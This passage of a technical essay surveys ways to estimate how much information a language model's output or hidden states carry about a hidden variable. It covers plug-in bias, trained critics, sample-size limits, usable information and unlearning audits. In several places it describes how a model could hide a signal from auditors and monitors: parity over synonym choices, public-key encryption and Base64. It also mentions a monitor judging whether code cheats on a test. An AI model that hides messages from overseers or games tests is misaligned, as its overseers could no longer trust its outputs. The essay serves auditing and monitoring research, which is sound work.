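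Replacing a text T with its category g(T) can lose information about S. By the data processing inequality, I(S;g(T)) is at most I(S;T). The estimate therefore approaches a ceiling for readers who see only the category, and a reader of the text itself may recover more. In the running example, sorting texts by whether they contain the marker word loses nothing, while sorting them by topic would lose all 0.029 bits. Clustering texts by meaning is risky when S affects style. If a secret instruction makes the model write "large" instead of "big", the two versions of a sentence end up in the same cluster.

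*Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* faces the same difficulty in genetics.

 

Dividing a gene's activity into a few bins "voluntarily erases information", in that paper's words. The signal at a single position in the DNA is often only a few thousandths of a bit, so even a small bias can exceed it.

Finer categories lose less information but bring back the bias. Both errors appear in an example where the text contains or omits each of ten marker words independently, with the running example's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Together the words carry 0.247 bits. An experimenter with 1,000 texts can sort them by one word, by the combination of three, and so on.

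| Words used | Categories | True information in the category | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.029 bits | 0.030 bits |
| 3 | 8 | 0.084 bits | 0.089 bits |
| 5 | 32 | 0.135 bits | 0.157 bits |
| 8 | 256 | 0.204 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.247 bits | 0.75 bits |

With few categories, the estimate is accurate for the category but far too low for the text. With many categories, it is far too high for both. Between five and eight words, it passes the true value for the text, 0.247 bits, but only because the two errors happen to cancel, and there is no way to tell from the data where this happens.

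Paninski describes a systematic way to choose the categories. The experimenter starts with coarse ones and refines them as data accumulate, so that the number of category combinations grows more slowly than the number of samples. If the categories eventually capture all the relevant detail, the estimate converges to the true mutual information.

The proof requires the experimenter to fix the categories without looking at the data. Otherwise the choice itself inflates the estimate. For a single word unrelated to S, the plug-in estimate from 1,000 texts averages 0.0007 bits. If the experimenter tests 1,000 such words and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be around 0.008 bits. Choosing the categories on one half of the data and counting on the other half avoids this.

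Even with a sensible grouping, there may be too few samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) covers answers grouped by meaning when an experimenter may have only ten answers to a question. The plug-in entropy of the groups is then too low, partly because some groups have not appeared. An estimator that adjusts the entropy for the estimated number of groups, including unseen ones, had the smallest squared error among the comparable estimators across five models and four data sets. The shortage is worse for mutual information, because H(T|S) requires a separate entropy estimate for each value of S, from only part of the sample.

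Single tokens are another ready-made set of categories. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) measure how much one token in a document reveals about another some distance away. They count pairs of tokens across many documents, apply the Miller–Madow correction, and repeat the procedure with vocabularies of different sizes. The estimated information falls quickly at short distances but stays above zero at long ones. Long-range connections in language would explain this, but so would leftover bias, which does not fade with distance. Shuffling the pairs at each distance would help separate the two.

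### Learned codes in a study of planning

A neural network can also learn the categories. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to investigate whether language models prepare for later tokens before writing the next one. It studies the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers they compute internally, rather than their output text, but the estimation problem is the same.

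Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a group of hidden states into one entry from a fixed list of codes and a decoder tries to reconstruct the hidden states from that entry. They trained separate encoders for the different kinds of hidden state, counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, and computed the plug-in estimate from those counts. In their experiment on web text, one list had 1,024 codes and the other had 64. They trained the encoders only to reconstruct hidden states, not to predict one code from another, which avoided the selection problem that arises when categories are picked because they seem informative.

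In sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the model's processing of the prompt and its later state fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. It did not decline in this way in a task of finding a path through a network of points. Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy. When the model gave one correct path, its earlier processing contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. In models trained in the usual way to predict the next token, it contained 7.6 times as much for short paths and 1.45 times as much for long ones.

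Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret only such comparisons, not the absolute values, because the length of the code list caps the estimate and the encoder discards an unknown amount of information. They argue that if the rest of the procedure stays the same, a change in the estimate must come from the variables themselves. This does not quite follow, because a code may preserve most of what matters for the next token but little of what matters ten tokens later. The estimate would then fall even if the information in the hidden states did not.

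If bias adds the same positive amount to both estimates in a ratio, it pulls the ratio towards 1, so it could hide a difference between the correct path and the decoy but could not create one. For example, true values of 0.07 and 0.01 bits have a ratio of 7, and adding 0.01 bits to each reduces it to 4.

Their error analysis uses the leading-term formula for the case in which all pairs of codes are possible, but prints it with the wrong sign. The bias is positive in that case, so the correction should be subtracted. Adding it, as printed, would double the error. They also tried Paninski's estimators and report that all methods gave practically identical values, which they attribute to sample sizes far larger than either list of codes. However, the bias depends on the product of the two lists' sizes. With 1,024 and 64 codes, the bias is about 0.046 bits at a million samples and 0.0046 bits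 at ten million.

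## Trained estimators and the limit set by sample size

Counting fails on raw text because whole replies almost never repeat. A trained model can learn from replies that are merely similar, so it can find a connection between S and the text even when every sample is different. The simplest method is to train a classifier that reads a text t and gives a probability q(s | t) to each value of S. The experimenter then measures its average log-loss, the average of −log₂ q(s | t) for the true value s, on texts that the classifier did not see in training. The estimate is

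Î = H(S) − average log-loss on held-out texts

If S is a fair yes or no and the log-loss is 0.7 bits, for example, the estimate is 0.3 bits.

### Why a classifier gives a lower bound

The ideal reader's average log-loss is H(S|T). Any other odds cost more, and the extra cost is the average divergence of those odds from the true ones:

average log-loss = H(S|T) + average of D(P(s | t)‖q(s | t))

A divergence is never negative, so the estimate is at most I(S;T) on average. This is Barber and Agakov's rule again, except that the odds are learned rather than computed from the model's token probabilities.

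Log-loss depends on the stated odds as well as on the guesses. Suppose a classifier has found the marker word of the running example but gives odds of 70:30 where 60:40 would be right. It guesses S correctly 60% of the time, as often as the ideal reader, yet its log-loss is 1.0035 bits, so the estimate is −0.0035 bits. Rescaling the odds using a separate set of texts would fix this. The experimenter can also ignore the odds and use the accuracy in Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound of 0.029 bits.

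The classifier must be tested on texts that it was not trained on. A large network can memorise 1,000 labelled replies and give every true label a probability close to 1. Its log-loss on those replies is close to zero, so the estimate is close to 1 bit even if the labels are random. The plug-in estimate gives the same false result on raw text. On new replies, a classifier that does no better than chance but gives odds of 99:1 on every guess has an average log-loss of 3.33 bits, so the estimate drops to −2.33 bits.

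Choosing the best of many classifiers by their held-out scores brings back part of the error that held-out testing removes, so the chosen classifier needs another test on new texts. Replies from the same conversation also belong on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.

For a reader who knows the prompt, the classifier should also take the prompt as input, and H(S|C) replaces H(S). The two entropies are equal if the experimenter assigns S at random without regard to the prompt. If S depends on the prompt in some unknown way, replacing H(S|C) with the log-loss of a second classifier trained on the prompts alone does not give a lower bound, because that log-loss can be higher than H(S|C).

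A finite test set adds random error. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a confidence interval that holds for any distribution. If no single loss can exceed F bits, then with probability 1 − δ the average over N texts is within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of its true mean. A classifier that never gives any value a probability below 1% has F = 6.64 bits, so a margin of 0.01 bits at 95% confidence requires about 810,000 texts. The ordinary standard error is usually much smaller. With the ideal reader's odds in the running example, it is 0.003 bits at 10,000 texts.

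### Estimators that train a critic

A classifier needs a probability for every value of S, which is impractical when S is a whole paragraph. Several estimators instead train a critic, a network that takes a value s and a text t and returns a single score f(s,t). Training raises the scores of real pairs relative to those of shuffled pairs, in which the text comes from a different sample. Three common methods differ in the quantity that the critic learns to maximise, here in nats:

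- MINE: (average of f over real pairs) − ln (average of e^f over shuffled pairs)
- NWJ: (average of f over real pairs) − (average of e^f over shuffled pairs) + 1
- InfoNCE: average over real pairs of f(s,t) − ln [(1/K) Σ e^f(sⱼ,t)], where the sum runs over K values of S including the true one

If the averages are exact, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE are each a lower bound on the mutual information for any critic. For MINE, weighting the shuffled pairs by e^f and rescaling gives a probability distribution over pairs. The MINE formula is the average, over real pairs, of the log-ratio of this distribution to the shuffled one, and no distribution can make that average larger than the mutual information. NWJ is never above MINE for the same critic, because ln x is never more than x − 1. InfoNCE is the guessing game used with known token probabilities, with the critic's scores in place of those probabilities.

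The best critic for all three is f = ln [P(t | s)/P(t)]. In the running example, its average over real pairs is 0.0201 nats, and the average of e^f over shuffled pairs is 1. MINE and NWJ therefore both give the true value, 0.0201 nats.

Like the guessing game, InfoNCE has a cap of ln K, and the cap also affects what the critic learns. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks trained on video with such objectives often capture only a few of the objects in a scene, because a few are enough to tell the true next frame from random ones. Similarly, a critic may need only the first few words of a long secret to tell it from 31 random alternatives.

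MINE and NWJ have no built-in cap, but their averages over shuffled pairs can depend on events too rare to appear in the sample. For example, if a model always prints a 20-bit code, the mutual information is 20 bits, or 13.86 nats. Suppose the critic's score f is 20 if the text contains the code it is paired with and 0 otherwise. A shuffled pair matches by chance once in 2^20 times. Over all possible pairs, these matches raise the average of e^f to about 464, and the MINE formula gives 20 − ln 464 = 13.86 nats. But a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs contains no match 99.9% of the time, and then the average of e^f is 1 and the estimate is 20 nats, or 28.9 bits, which is more than the code's 20 bits of entropy.

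With this critic, the correct value of the NWJ formula is −443 nats. A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs nearly always gives 20 nats, and about once in a thousand times gives −485,000. These estimates average out to the correct value, so for a fixed critic and fresh data NWJ is still a lower bound on average, though a single estimate is useless here. MINE lacks that guarantee because it subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average.

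SMILE, which Song and Ermon introduced in 2019, limits this variance by clipping e^f in the shuffled average. Clipping can make the subtracted term too small, so the estimate can exceed the true mutual information and is not a lower bound. In the example, clipping e^f at e^5 keeps the estimate at about 20 nats however many pairs there are.

The 2018 paper that introduced MINE claimed that the number of samples the estimator needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality requires the range of the quantity being averaged, which here is e^f, but the proof uses the range of f. With the correct range, the required number of samples grows exponentially.

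McAllester and Stratos also compared the methods on pairs of random vectors with known mutual information, training each for 3,000 steps on 128 pairs at a time. When the true value was 106.3 nats, InfoNCE gave 4.85, its cap of ln 128, while MINE gave 34.6 and NWJ 50.5. When the true value was 4.13 nats, below the cap, the three gave between 1.99 and 2.73. These are best cases, since they chose each method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value. They report that MINE and NWJ were otherwise highly unstable.

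### No method can guarantee much more than ln N

Better critics cannot remove the limit on long secrets. McAllester and Stratos consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number B. They require B to be a valid lower bound on the mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that, for N of at least 50 and any distribution, such a procedure satisfies

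B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. In bits, the limit is 2 log₂ N + 7.2. It is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. To guarantee 100 bits, a procedure would need about 90 trillion samples.

A sample with no repeats could come from a moderately long list or an endless one. Suppose an experimenter collects 1,000 conversations, each with a different hidden instruction that the reply repeats word for word. The instructions may come from a practically endless supply, with hundreds of bits of entropy, or from a list of ten million, which limits the mutual information to at most 23.3 bits. Since 1,000 draws from that list are all different 95% of the time, a procedure that returned more than 23.3 bits for every sample without repeats would be wrong 95% of the time when the instructions came from the list.

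The proof applies this idea to any distribution with enough values. It sorts the values from most to least probable, keeps the first kN², where k is a constant, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over kN² other values. Each of these rare values has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), so by the arithmetic of the birthday paradox, the chance that any of them appears twice among N samples is about 1/(2k). Without such a repeat, the samples look the same as before, apart from the names of the rare values. The altered distribution has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), and a valid lower bound must usually stay below that. The bound must usually stay below the same limit for the original distribution, because it is computed from samples that usually look the same. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so the limit also applies to lower bounds on mutual information.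 With k = 34, the limit is 2 ln N + 4.2, slightly below the stated figure.

McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for an experimenter who can compute the joint probability of any pair but must estimate the marginal probabilities from samples. In that case, no guaranteed bound can exceed ln N.

### Long secrets and yes-or-no variables

The theorem covers only procedures that have to work for every distribution. Someone who draws the secrets from a known distribution already knows H(S), so the classifier method can certify far more. Suppose an experimenter gives the model a fresh random 100-bit key in each of 100 conversations, and a simple program recovers the whole key from the reply every time. The program's true error rate is then below 4.5% with 99% confidence, and by Fano's inequality the text carries at least 95 bits about the key. The theorem's limit for 100 samples is 20.5 bits.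 That limit still applies in full to the instructions that companies write for their chatbots, because nobody knows their entropy.

For such cases, McAllester and Stratos suggest subtracting one cross-entropy from another, as Chen and colleagues later did with the two halves of a passage. Using language models trained for the purpose, McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, which makes the true value zero, they got −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors of that size are small relative to 120 bits but larger than the information in a hidden yes-or-no answer, which is at most one bit.

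A yes-or-no variable has at most 1 bit of entropy, or 0.69 nats, so the theorem never restricts it. The difficulty is finding the signal. Suppose a reply contains 20 independent choices between synonyms, such as "big" or "large", and the model picks the longer word an odd number of times when S = 1 and an even number when S = 0. The text then carries the full bit. But any 19 of the choices look the same under both values, so a classifier that improves by picking up one clue at a time would find none. Its log-loss would stay at 1 bit and the estimate at zero, even with a million labelled replies.

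### Lower bounds in an audit

A log-loss of 0.7 bits on a fair yes-or-no variable shows that the text carries at least 0.3 bits, because no classifier could achieve that loss if the text carried less. A log-loss of 1 bit shows only that this classifier found nothing. A lower bound can therefore support the claim that a text leaks information, but the claim that it leaks no more than a certain amount requires an upper bound.

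Kaneko and Baldwin needed to know how much information one reply carries to calculate how many queries an attacker must make. They trained MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE critics and took the largest of the three estimates, which they describe as conservative and still a lower bound. The largest of three lower bounds is the tightest valid one if the averages are exact, but when they are estimated from samples, taking the largest also favors estimates that are too high by chance. If three independent estimates were each correct on average with the same normally distributed error, the largest would be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The errors in this study are probably related because the three critics have the same design, so the effect may be smaller.

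Whether an underestimate is cautious depends on how it is used. Kaneko and Baldwin calculate the minimum number of queries an attack needs by dividing by the information per query, so a low estimate makes the attack look harder than it is. For an attacker who wants a 90% chance of recovering a 20-bit code, the sound version of their limit gives a minimum of 17/I queries, where I is the information per query in bits. If the true value is 0.5 bits, the minimum is 34 queries. An estimate of 0.1 bits would raise it to 170, and a company that allowed 100 queries would wrongly believe it was safe.

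Nor does combining three formulas help if all the critics overlook the same thing. Each of Kaneko and Baldwin's critics reads the output through RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They froze its original parameters and trained only two added layers and a small network on top. Any signal that the frozen part discards is lost to all three estimates. (They used batches of 32, which caps InfoNCE at 5 bits, but the variable in their experiments was a success label with at most 1 bit of entropy.)

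Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, defend a lower bound more directly. They studied unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer retains particular training data. Their audit examines the model's hidden states rather than its text. It trains two simple classifiers to tell whether a passage belongs to the data the model should have forgotten. One uses the hidden states of the original model and the other uses those of the changed model, and training pushes the two to give the same odds. Goel and colleagues define residual knowledge as the entropy of the label minus the classifiers' average log-loss.

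In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the unlearning method gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge and another method, RMU, left 0.08 bits. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits. Goel and colleagues concede that the estimator gives a lower bound but call this "a practical strength" for an audit, because a high score is enough to fail the unlearning process. That argument is correct if the score comes from data the classifiers have not seen.

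However, Goel and colleagues also write that as residual knowledge approaches zero, it could serve as "a robust certificate" of successful unlearning. A lower bound cannot certify this, because a low value such as the 0.08 bits for RMU may mean either that little information remains or that the two logistic regressions could not find the rest. Residual knowledge also leaves out anything that only the changed model's hidden states reveal. The retrained model shows that the audit gives a score near zero when the information is absent, but not that it gives a high score whenever the information is present. To test that, an auditor could plant a signal of known strength in the hidden states and check whether the classifiers detect it, though success would show only that they can detect similar signals.

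The audit's residual knowledge score correlated better with the success of attacks that recover forgotten material than a standard test of training-set membership did. For attacks by further training on Llama, the correlation was 0.60 for the score and 0.41 for the membership test. This supports using the score to compare unlearning methods, which is a weaker claim than certifying that no knowledge remains.

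### CLUB and the learned upper bound

A guarantee that little leaks needs an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues published one in 2020 called CLUB, and Chen and colleagues used a version of it to check their estimates for English prose. Its formula is

(average of log P(t | s) over real pairs) − (average of log P(t | s) over shuffled pairs)

The mutual information has the same first term but subtracts the average of log P(t). For each text, P(t) is the average of P(t | s) over the values of S, and the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average. The term that CLUB subtracts is therefore never larger than the average of log P(t), so CLUB's result is never below the mutual information.

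This proof requires the true P(t | s). When that is unknown, users of CLUB train a model q(t | s) and use it in both averages, and the result may no longer be an upper bound. In the extreme case, a model that has learned nothing about S gives each text the same probability under every value of S. The two averages are then equal, so the estimate is zero however much the text reveals about S.

A partly trained model can also push CLUB's estimate below the true mutual information. In the running example, suppose q gives the marker word a probability of a when S = 1 and 1 − a when S = 0. CLUB then gives 0.1 × log₂[a/(1 − a)] bits. The correct a = 0.6 gives a valid upper bound, but a = 0.52 gives only 0.012 bits, which is below the true value of 0.029 bits. The estimate is too low whenever a is less than about 0.55, which means the model has learned less than about half of the effect of S on the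 marker word.

InfoNCE and CLUB can both give estimates near zero because their networks have failed to detect a real dependence. Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, credit the two methods with lower variance and better stability, but neither property prevents this error.

Wang, Sharma and Li instead calculated the exact mutual information between pairs of positions in Sudoku grids and protein sequences, using a model's own probabilities. They fixed one position to each possible token in turn and recorded how the probabilities elsewhere changed. They then trained a small network to predict the mutual information from the model's hidden states. Once trained, the network is much faster than the exact calculation, but its predictions can be too high or too low.

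### INFO-SEDD

Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026) use a generative model instead of a critic in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*. Their estimator, INFO-SEDD, relies on discrete diffusion, which replaces the tokens of a sequence with blanks at random times until only blanks remain. A network learns to reverse this process. For each blank, it estimates how probable the sequence would be with each possible token filled in, relative to its probability with the blank left in place.

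To estimate I(S;T), Foresti and colleagues treat S and T as one joined sequence. Let a be the network's ratio for some token at a blank in T when the network also sees whatever is left of S, and let b be the ratio when S is completely blank. If S reveals nothing about that token, a and b are equal. Each candidate token contributes

a ln(a/b) − a + b

which is zero when a = b and positive otherwise. Blanks in S contribute in the same way, with T blanked out for comparison. Erasing tokens gradually destroys the connection between S and T, and these contributions measure how fast the information disappears. Weighting them by the rate of erasure and adding them up over the whole process gives the mutual information. One network is enough, because blanking out S completely turns a model of the pair into a model of T alone.

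Foresti and colleagues tested the method on artificial sequences with known mutual information. They trained each estimator on 100,000 samples in batches of 1,024 and repeated the experiment ten times. The average estimates, in nats, were:

| True value | INFO-SEDD | MINE | NWJ | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 23.1 |
| 30 | 29.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 21.8 |
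| 40 | 39.1 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 20.1 |
| 50 | 47.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 19.0 |

MINE and SMILE gave lower estimates for a true value of 50 than for 20, so they would rank those two cases in the wrong order. SMILE also overestimated the true value twice, which can happen because it isn't guaranteed to give a lower bound. MINE's estimates in the first row varied widely, with a mean of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 6.3.

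INFO-SEDD is far more accurate here, which is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's result. Their limit for 100,000 samples is 28 nats, so no method could guarantee a bound of 47.8 nats, but an estimate can still be close to the truth. The artificial data also suit a learned model, because Foresti and colleagues built the high-information sequences by joining independent pieces. The mutual information of these pieces adds up, so the network can learn each one separately. The words of an ordinary reply depend on one another in more complicated ways.

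INFO-SEDD's advantage disappears when there is little mutual information. In a smaller benchmark with true values from 0 to 5 nats, Foresti and colleagues found that no estimator was clearly best. For a true value of 1 nat, INFO-SEDD gave 0.92 and MINE gave 1.00. For independent variables, INFO-SEDD gave 0.116 nats and MINE gave 0.018. None of the contributions to INFO-SEDD's estimate can be negative, so any error is upward when the true value is zero. By Fano's inequality, 0.116 nats would allow a reader to guess a fair yes-or-no variable with up to 74% accuracy, but no reader can exceed 50% when the variables are independent.

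The true mutual information is not known for real text, so Foresti and colleagues checked whether the estimates change as they should. They took news articles and summaries written by the model BART, paired each summary with its own article with probability ρ, and otherwise picked an article at random. If we knew which pairs were genuine, the mutual information would be ρ times its value for genuine pairs. Not knowing lowers it by at most 1 bit, because whether a pair is genuine is a yes-or-no fact, so a graph of mutual information against ρ should be nearly a straight line.

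INFO-SEDD followed this line more closely than the other methods. SMILE's estimates also rose roughly in a straight line, but they were implausibly low. The test checks only proportions, so an estimator that always returned half the true value would also pass. To judge the size of the estimates, Foresti and colleagues used published entropy rates for English, which put the entropy of a summary of this length at 256 or 303 nats. Those figures are only upper bounds on the mutual information.

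In another test, closer to the case of a hidden yes or no, Foresti and colleagues took 100,000 DNA sequences, each labelled human or worm, and randomised a growing share of the labels. They compared the estimates with a reference value, the entropy of the label minus H(accuracy) for a trained classifier. A version of INFO-SEDD that blanks out only the label matched this reference closely. But the reference is the lower bound on mutual information that Fano's inequality gives for that accuracy. The true value may be higher, so a close match does not show that the estimate is accurate.

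Foresti and colleagues prove a limit on the size of INFO-SEDD's error but not its direction, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The error is at most the sum of a term proportional to the network's error in the ratios and a term for ending the process before everything is blank. The second term shrinks quickly if the process runs longer, but the first is unknown in practice.

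The direction is easier to see for a single yes-or-no label. If only the label is blanked out and the network's probabilities for it add up to 1, the contributions combine into the average divergence between the network's odds after reading the text and its odds before. Overconfidence therefore raises this estimate, whereas it lowers one based on held-out log-loss. In the running example, the classifier that gives 70:30 odds has an average divergence of 0.119 bits and a log-loss estimate of −0.0035 bits, while the true value is 0.029 bits.

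## What a reader with limited means can extract

The ceiling assumes an ideal reader who works out the exact odds on S, however long the calculation takes. It therefore includes information that no actual reader has time to extract, and can be far above what any reader will achieve. Public-key encryption is the extreme case, because the ciphertext and public key together determine the message, but no known method recovers it in a practical amount of time without the private key.

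### Information that is present but out of reach

In public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message with a published key, but decrypting it in a reasonable time requires the matching private key. Diffie and Hellman proposed the idea in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). They also wanted two people to agree on a key over an open line, and required only that an eavesdropper could not feasibly compute the key from the overheard messages.

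Suppose a model encrypts a yes or no with a public key that the reader knows, and prints the result. Two different messages can never produce the same ciphertext, because then the rightful recipient could not decrypt it either. The text and the public key therefore determine S, and for a fair yes-or-no variable

I(S;T|public key) = H(S|public key) − H(S|T, public key) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The ideal reader is right every time. It can, for example, generate a key pair from every possible random seed until the public key matches, and then decrypt. There are about 10^77 256-bit seeds, so a computer that tried 10^18 a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

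The model must mix fresh random digits into each encryption. Otherwise, as *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* points out, the reader can encrypt "yes" and "no" with the public key and see which result matches the text. If the scheme is semantically secure, anything a feasible program can work out about the message from the ciphertext, another feasible program can work out almost as well without it. The accuracy of a reader limited to feasible programs then stays very close to 50%, although the ceiling is 100%.

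The one-time pad also limits the reader to 50% accuracy, but its text is independent of S, and giving the reader the key raises the information from 0 bits to 1. With public-key encryption, the private key adds 0 bits because the text and the public key already determine S. It still raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to 100%, because it saves the reader work that mutual information doesn't measure.

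Shannon asked in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) how secure a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. *On the thermodynamics of perfect unconditional security* (2021) calls today's usual key exchanges "not secure at all" by that standard, because the eavesdropper already has all the data needed to break them. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, and a quantum computer could solve many of them efficiently. The eavesdropper would still have the information even if hardness were proved, and *From Information Theory Puzzles in Deletion Channels to Deniability in Quantum Cryptography* (2020) notes that such a proof would only free a scheme from an unproven assumption.

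### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity for readers with limited means. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use. V might contain every logistic regression on word counts, or every version of a certain language model that further training can produce. Each predictor f takes either a text t or an empty input ∅ and returns odds on S. The definition compares the lowest average log-loss that any member of V can reach without the text and with it:

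H_V(S) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](s)

H_V(S|T) = lowest average of −log₂ f[t](s)

I_V(T→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|T)

The last line is the usable information, or V-information. Xu and colleagues require that the reader be able to ignore the text, so if a predictor in V returns particular odds for some input, V must also contain a predictor that returns those odds for every input. This ensures that usable information is never negative.

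If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. The best predictor gives the true probabilities, so the lowest expected loss is H(S) without the text and H(S|T) with it, and the difference between them is the mutual information.

With a smaller family, the usable information can be far below the mutual information. In the reply with 20 choices between synonyms, where S determines whether the number of longer words is odd or even, the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each word. No single word is related to S, so the regression predicts best when every weight is zero, and the usable information for this family is exactly zero.

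A short program can change that by counting the longer words and appending "odd" or "even" to the reply. The logistic regression then needs only one word, and the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1. Decoding a Base64 instruction also raises the usable information for an auditor who cannot decode it, as does translating a Polish reply for someone who reads only English. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, a public-key cipher, where decryption raises the usable information from about zero. The data processing inequality therefore fails for usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that it still holds for mutual information because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

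Usable information also depends on direction, while mutual information is the same both ways. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but few can recover the message from the ciphertext, so a feasible family may contain a good predictor for one direction and none for the other.

*Data Checklist* also says that the usable amount is less than the mutual information when the family is limited. That is guaranteed only if the family contains a predictor that gives the true odds on S without the text. Suppose that in the running example every predictor must return odds of either 60:40 or 40:60. Without the text, the best loss is 1.029 bits, whereas even odds would give a loss of 1 bit. With the text, the best loss is 0.971 bits, so the usable information is 0.058 bits, twice the mutual information. Most trained classifiers can return any fixed odds, so this problem is rare for a yes-or-no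 variable.

Usable information measures what the best reader in a family can extract, and the reader actually in use may do much worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems whose inputs carry the same one bit of usable information, relative to the same family. One system never errs, and the other is wrong half the time.

### Estimating it from samples

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from N samples with a guarantee. The estimate comes from fitting the best predictor in V to the samples, once with the texts and once without. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate is within

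4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true value, in nats. R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how closely its members can match random noise on N samples.

The second term is the same for every family with the same B. If every predictor gives each possible value of S a probability of at least 1%, B is 4.6 nats, and at 95% confidence the term falls to a hundredth of a bit at about 13 million texts. The first term depends on the size of the family. By a standard result, R is at most B √(2 ln M / N) for a finite list of M predictors, so going from a thousand predictors to a million raises this limit by only 41%. But a network that can memorise N arbitrary labels can fit noise almost perfectly, which makes the guarantee worthless. A very small family has a tight guarantee but may miss the connection between S and the text altogether.

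Testing on new texts avoids the memorisation problem. If H(S) is known, a trained classifier's held-out estimate is, on average, no higher than the usable information for its family. The estimate may be lower because training may not find the best classifier in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that finding the best one is not guaranteed for large language models.

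A guarantee for usable information is compatible with McAllester and Stratos's theorem, because usable information can exceed mutual information. The theorem shows that no method valid for every distribution can certify much more than 2 ln N nats of mutual information from N samples. Suppose hidden instructions come from a list of ten million, so that the text carries at most 23.3 bits about them. Language models too small to store the list might have an average log-loss of 200 bits on an instruction without the reply, and almost none when given a reply that repeats it word for word. The usable information for this family of models is then nearly 200 bits, and a modest sample may be enough to confirm it. Most of those bits arise because the models cannot store the list.

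### Readers who know the context

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to a reader who already has C:

I_V(T→S|C) = H_V(S|C) − H_V(S|C,T)

Conditional usable information can be estimated by comparing two predictors, one trained on the context and the text together, and the other on the context with a constant in place of the text. Earlier work usually trained one predictor on each source alone and subtracted their scores, which can hide what the text adds. Suppose S is a yes-or-no fact with both answers equally likely, and the prompt reveals it in half of all conversations while the reply reveals it in the other half. Each source alone gives a capable reader 0.5 bits about S, so subtraction gives zero. The conditional usable information is 0.5 bits, because the reply reveals S whenever the prompt does not.

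Hewitt and colleagues used the method to study where language models represent parts of speech. In the model ELMo, subtracting the score for the word alone gave 0.20 bits for one layer and 0.16 for the next, while the conditional version gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word itself already provides.

A limited reader can also fail to combine two sources. For a reader who has the key to a one-time pad, I(S;T|key) = 1 bit. But a logistic regression on the key and the text gets zero usable bits, because it can add up evidence from each but cannot check whether the key and the text are equal.

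### Two ways for a reader to fall short

Usable information describes what a family of readers could do at best. Anwar and colleagues look instead at one particular reader and split its shortfall into two parts. Their reader is a monitor that sees the prompt C and the model's reasoning T, but not its output O, and predicts a property S of the output, such as whether code cheats on a test. An ideal reader would calculate

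P(s | t, c) = Σ P(o | t, c) P(s | o, c), summed over possible outputs o.

An actual reader has an imperfect estimate q(o | t, c) of what the model will write and an imperfect judgement v(s | o, c) of whether that output has the property. The reader combines them in the same way to get a probability m(s | t, c). Anwar and colleagues prove that this reader's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal reader's, where ε is the average divergence of m from the true probabilities, in nats.

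To see why, let s* be the ideal reader's guess for a given text and ŝ the actual reader's. The loss in accuracy is P(s*) − P(ŝ). Since the actual reader preferred ŝ, m(s*) is at most m(ŝ), so the loss is at most [P(s*) − m(s*)] + [m(ŝ) − P(ŝ)]. This is no more than the sum of the absolute differences between P and m, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of their KL divergence. The factor of two, unnecessary in the bound on accuracy gains, is needed here because the reader can underrate s* and overrate ŝ at the same time.

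The divergence ε is in turn at most the sum of two terms:

- The information gap, the average of D(P(o | t, c)‖q(o | t, c)), measures how wrongly the reader predicts the output from the reasoning.
- The elicitation error, the average of D(P(s | o, c)‖v(s | o, c)), measures how wrongly the reader would judge the property if it saw the output.

The proof starts with the output and the property together. By the chain rule, the divergence between the truth and the reader's beliefs about the pair is exactly the sum of the two terms. The reader's final odds concern only the property, and dropping the output from the comparison cannot increase the divergence.

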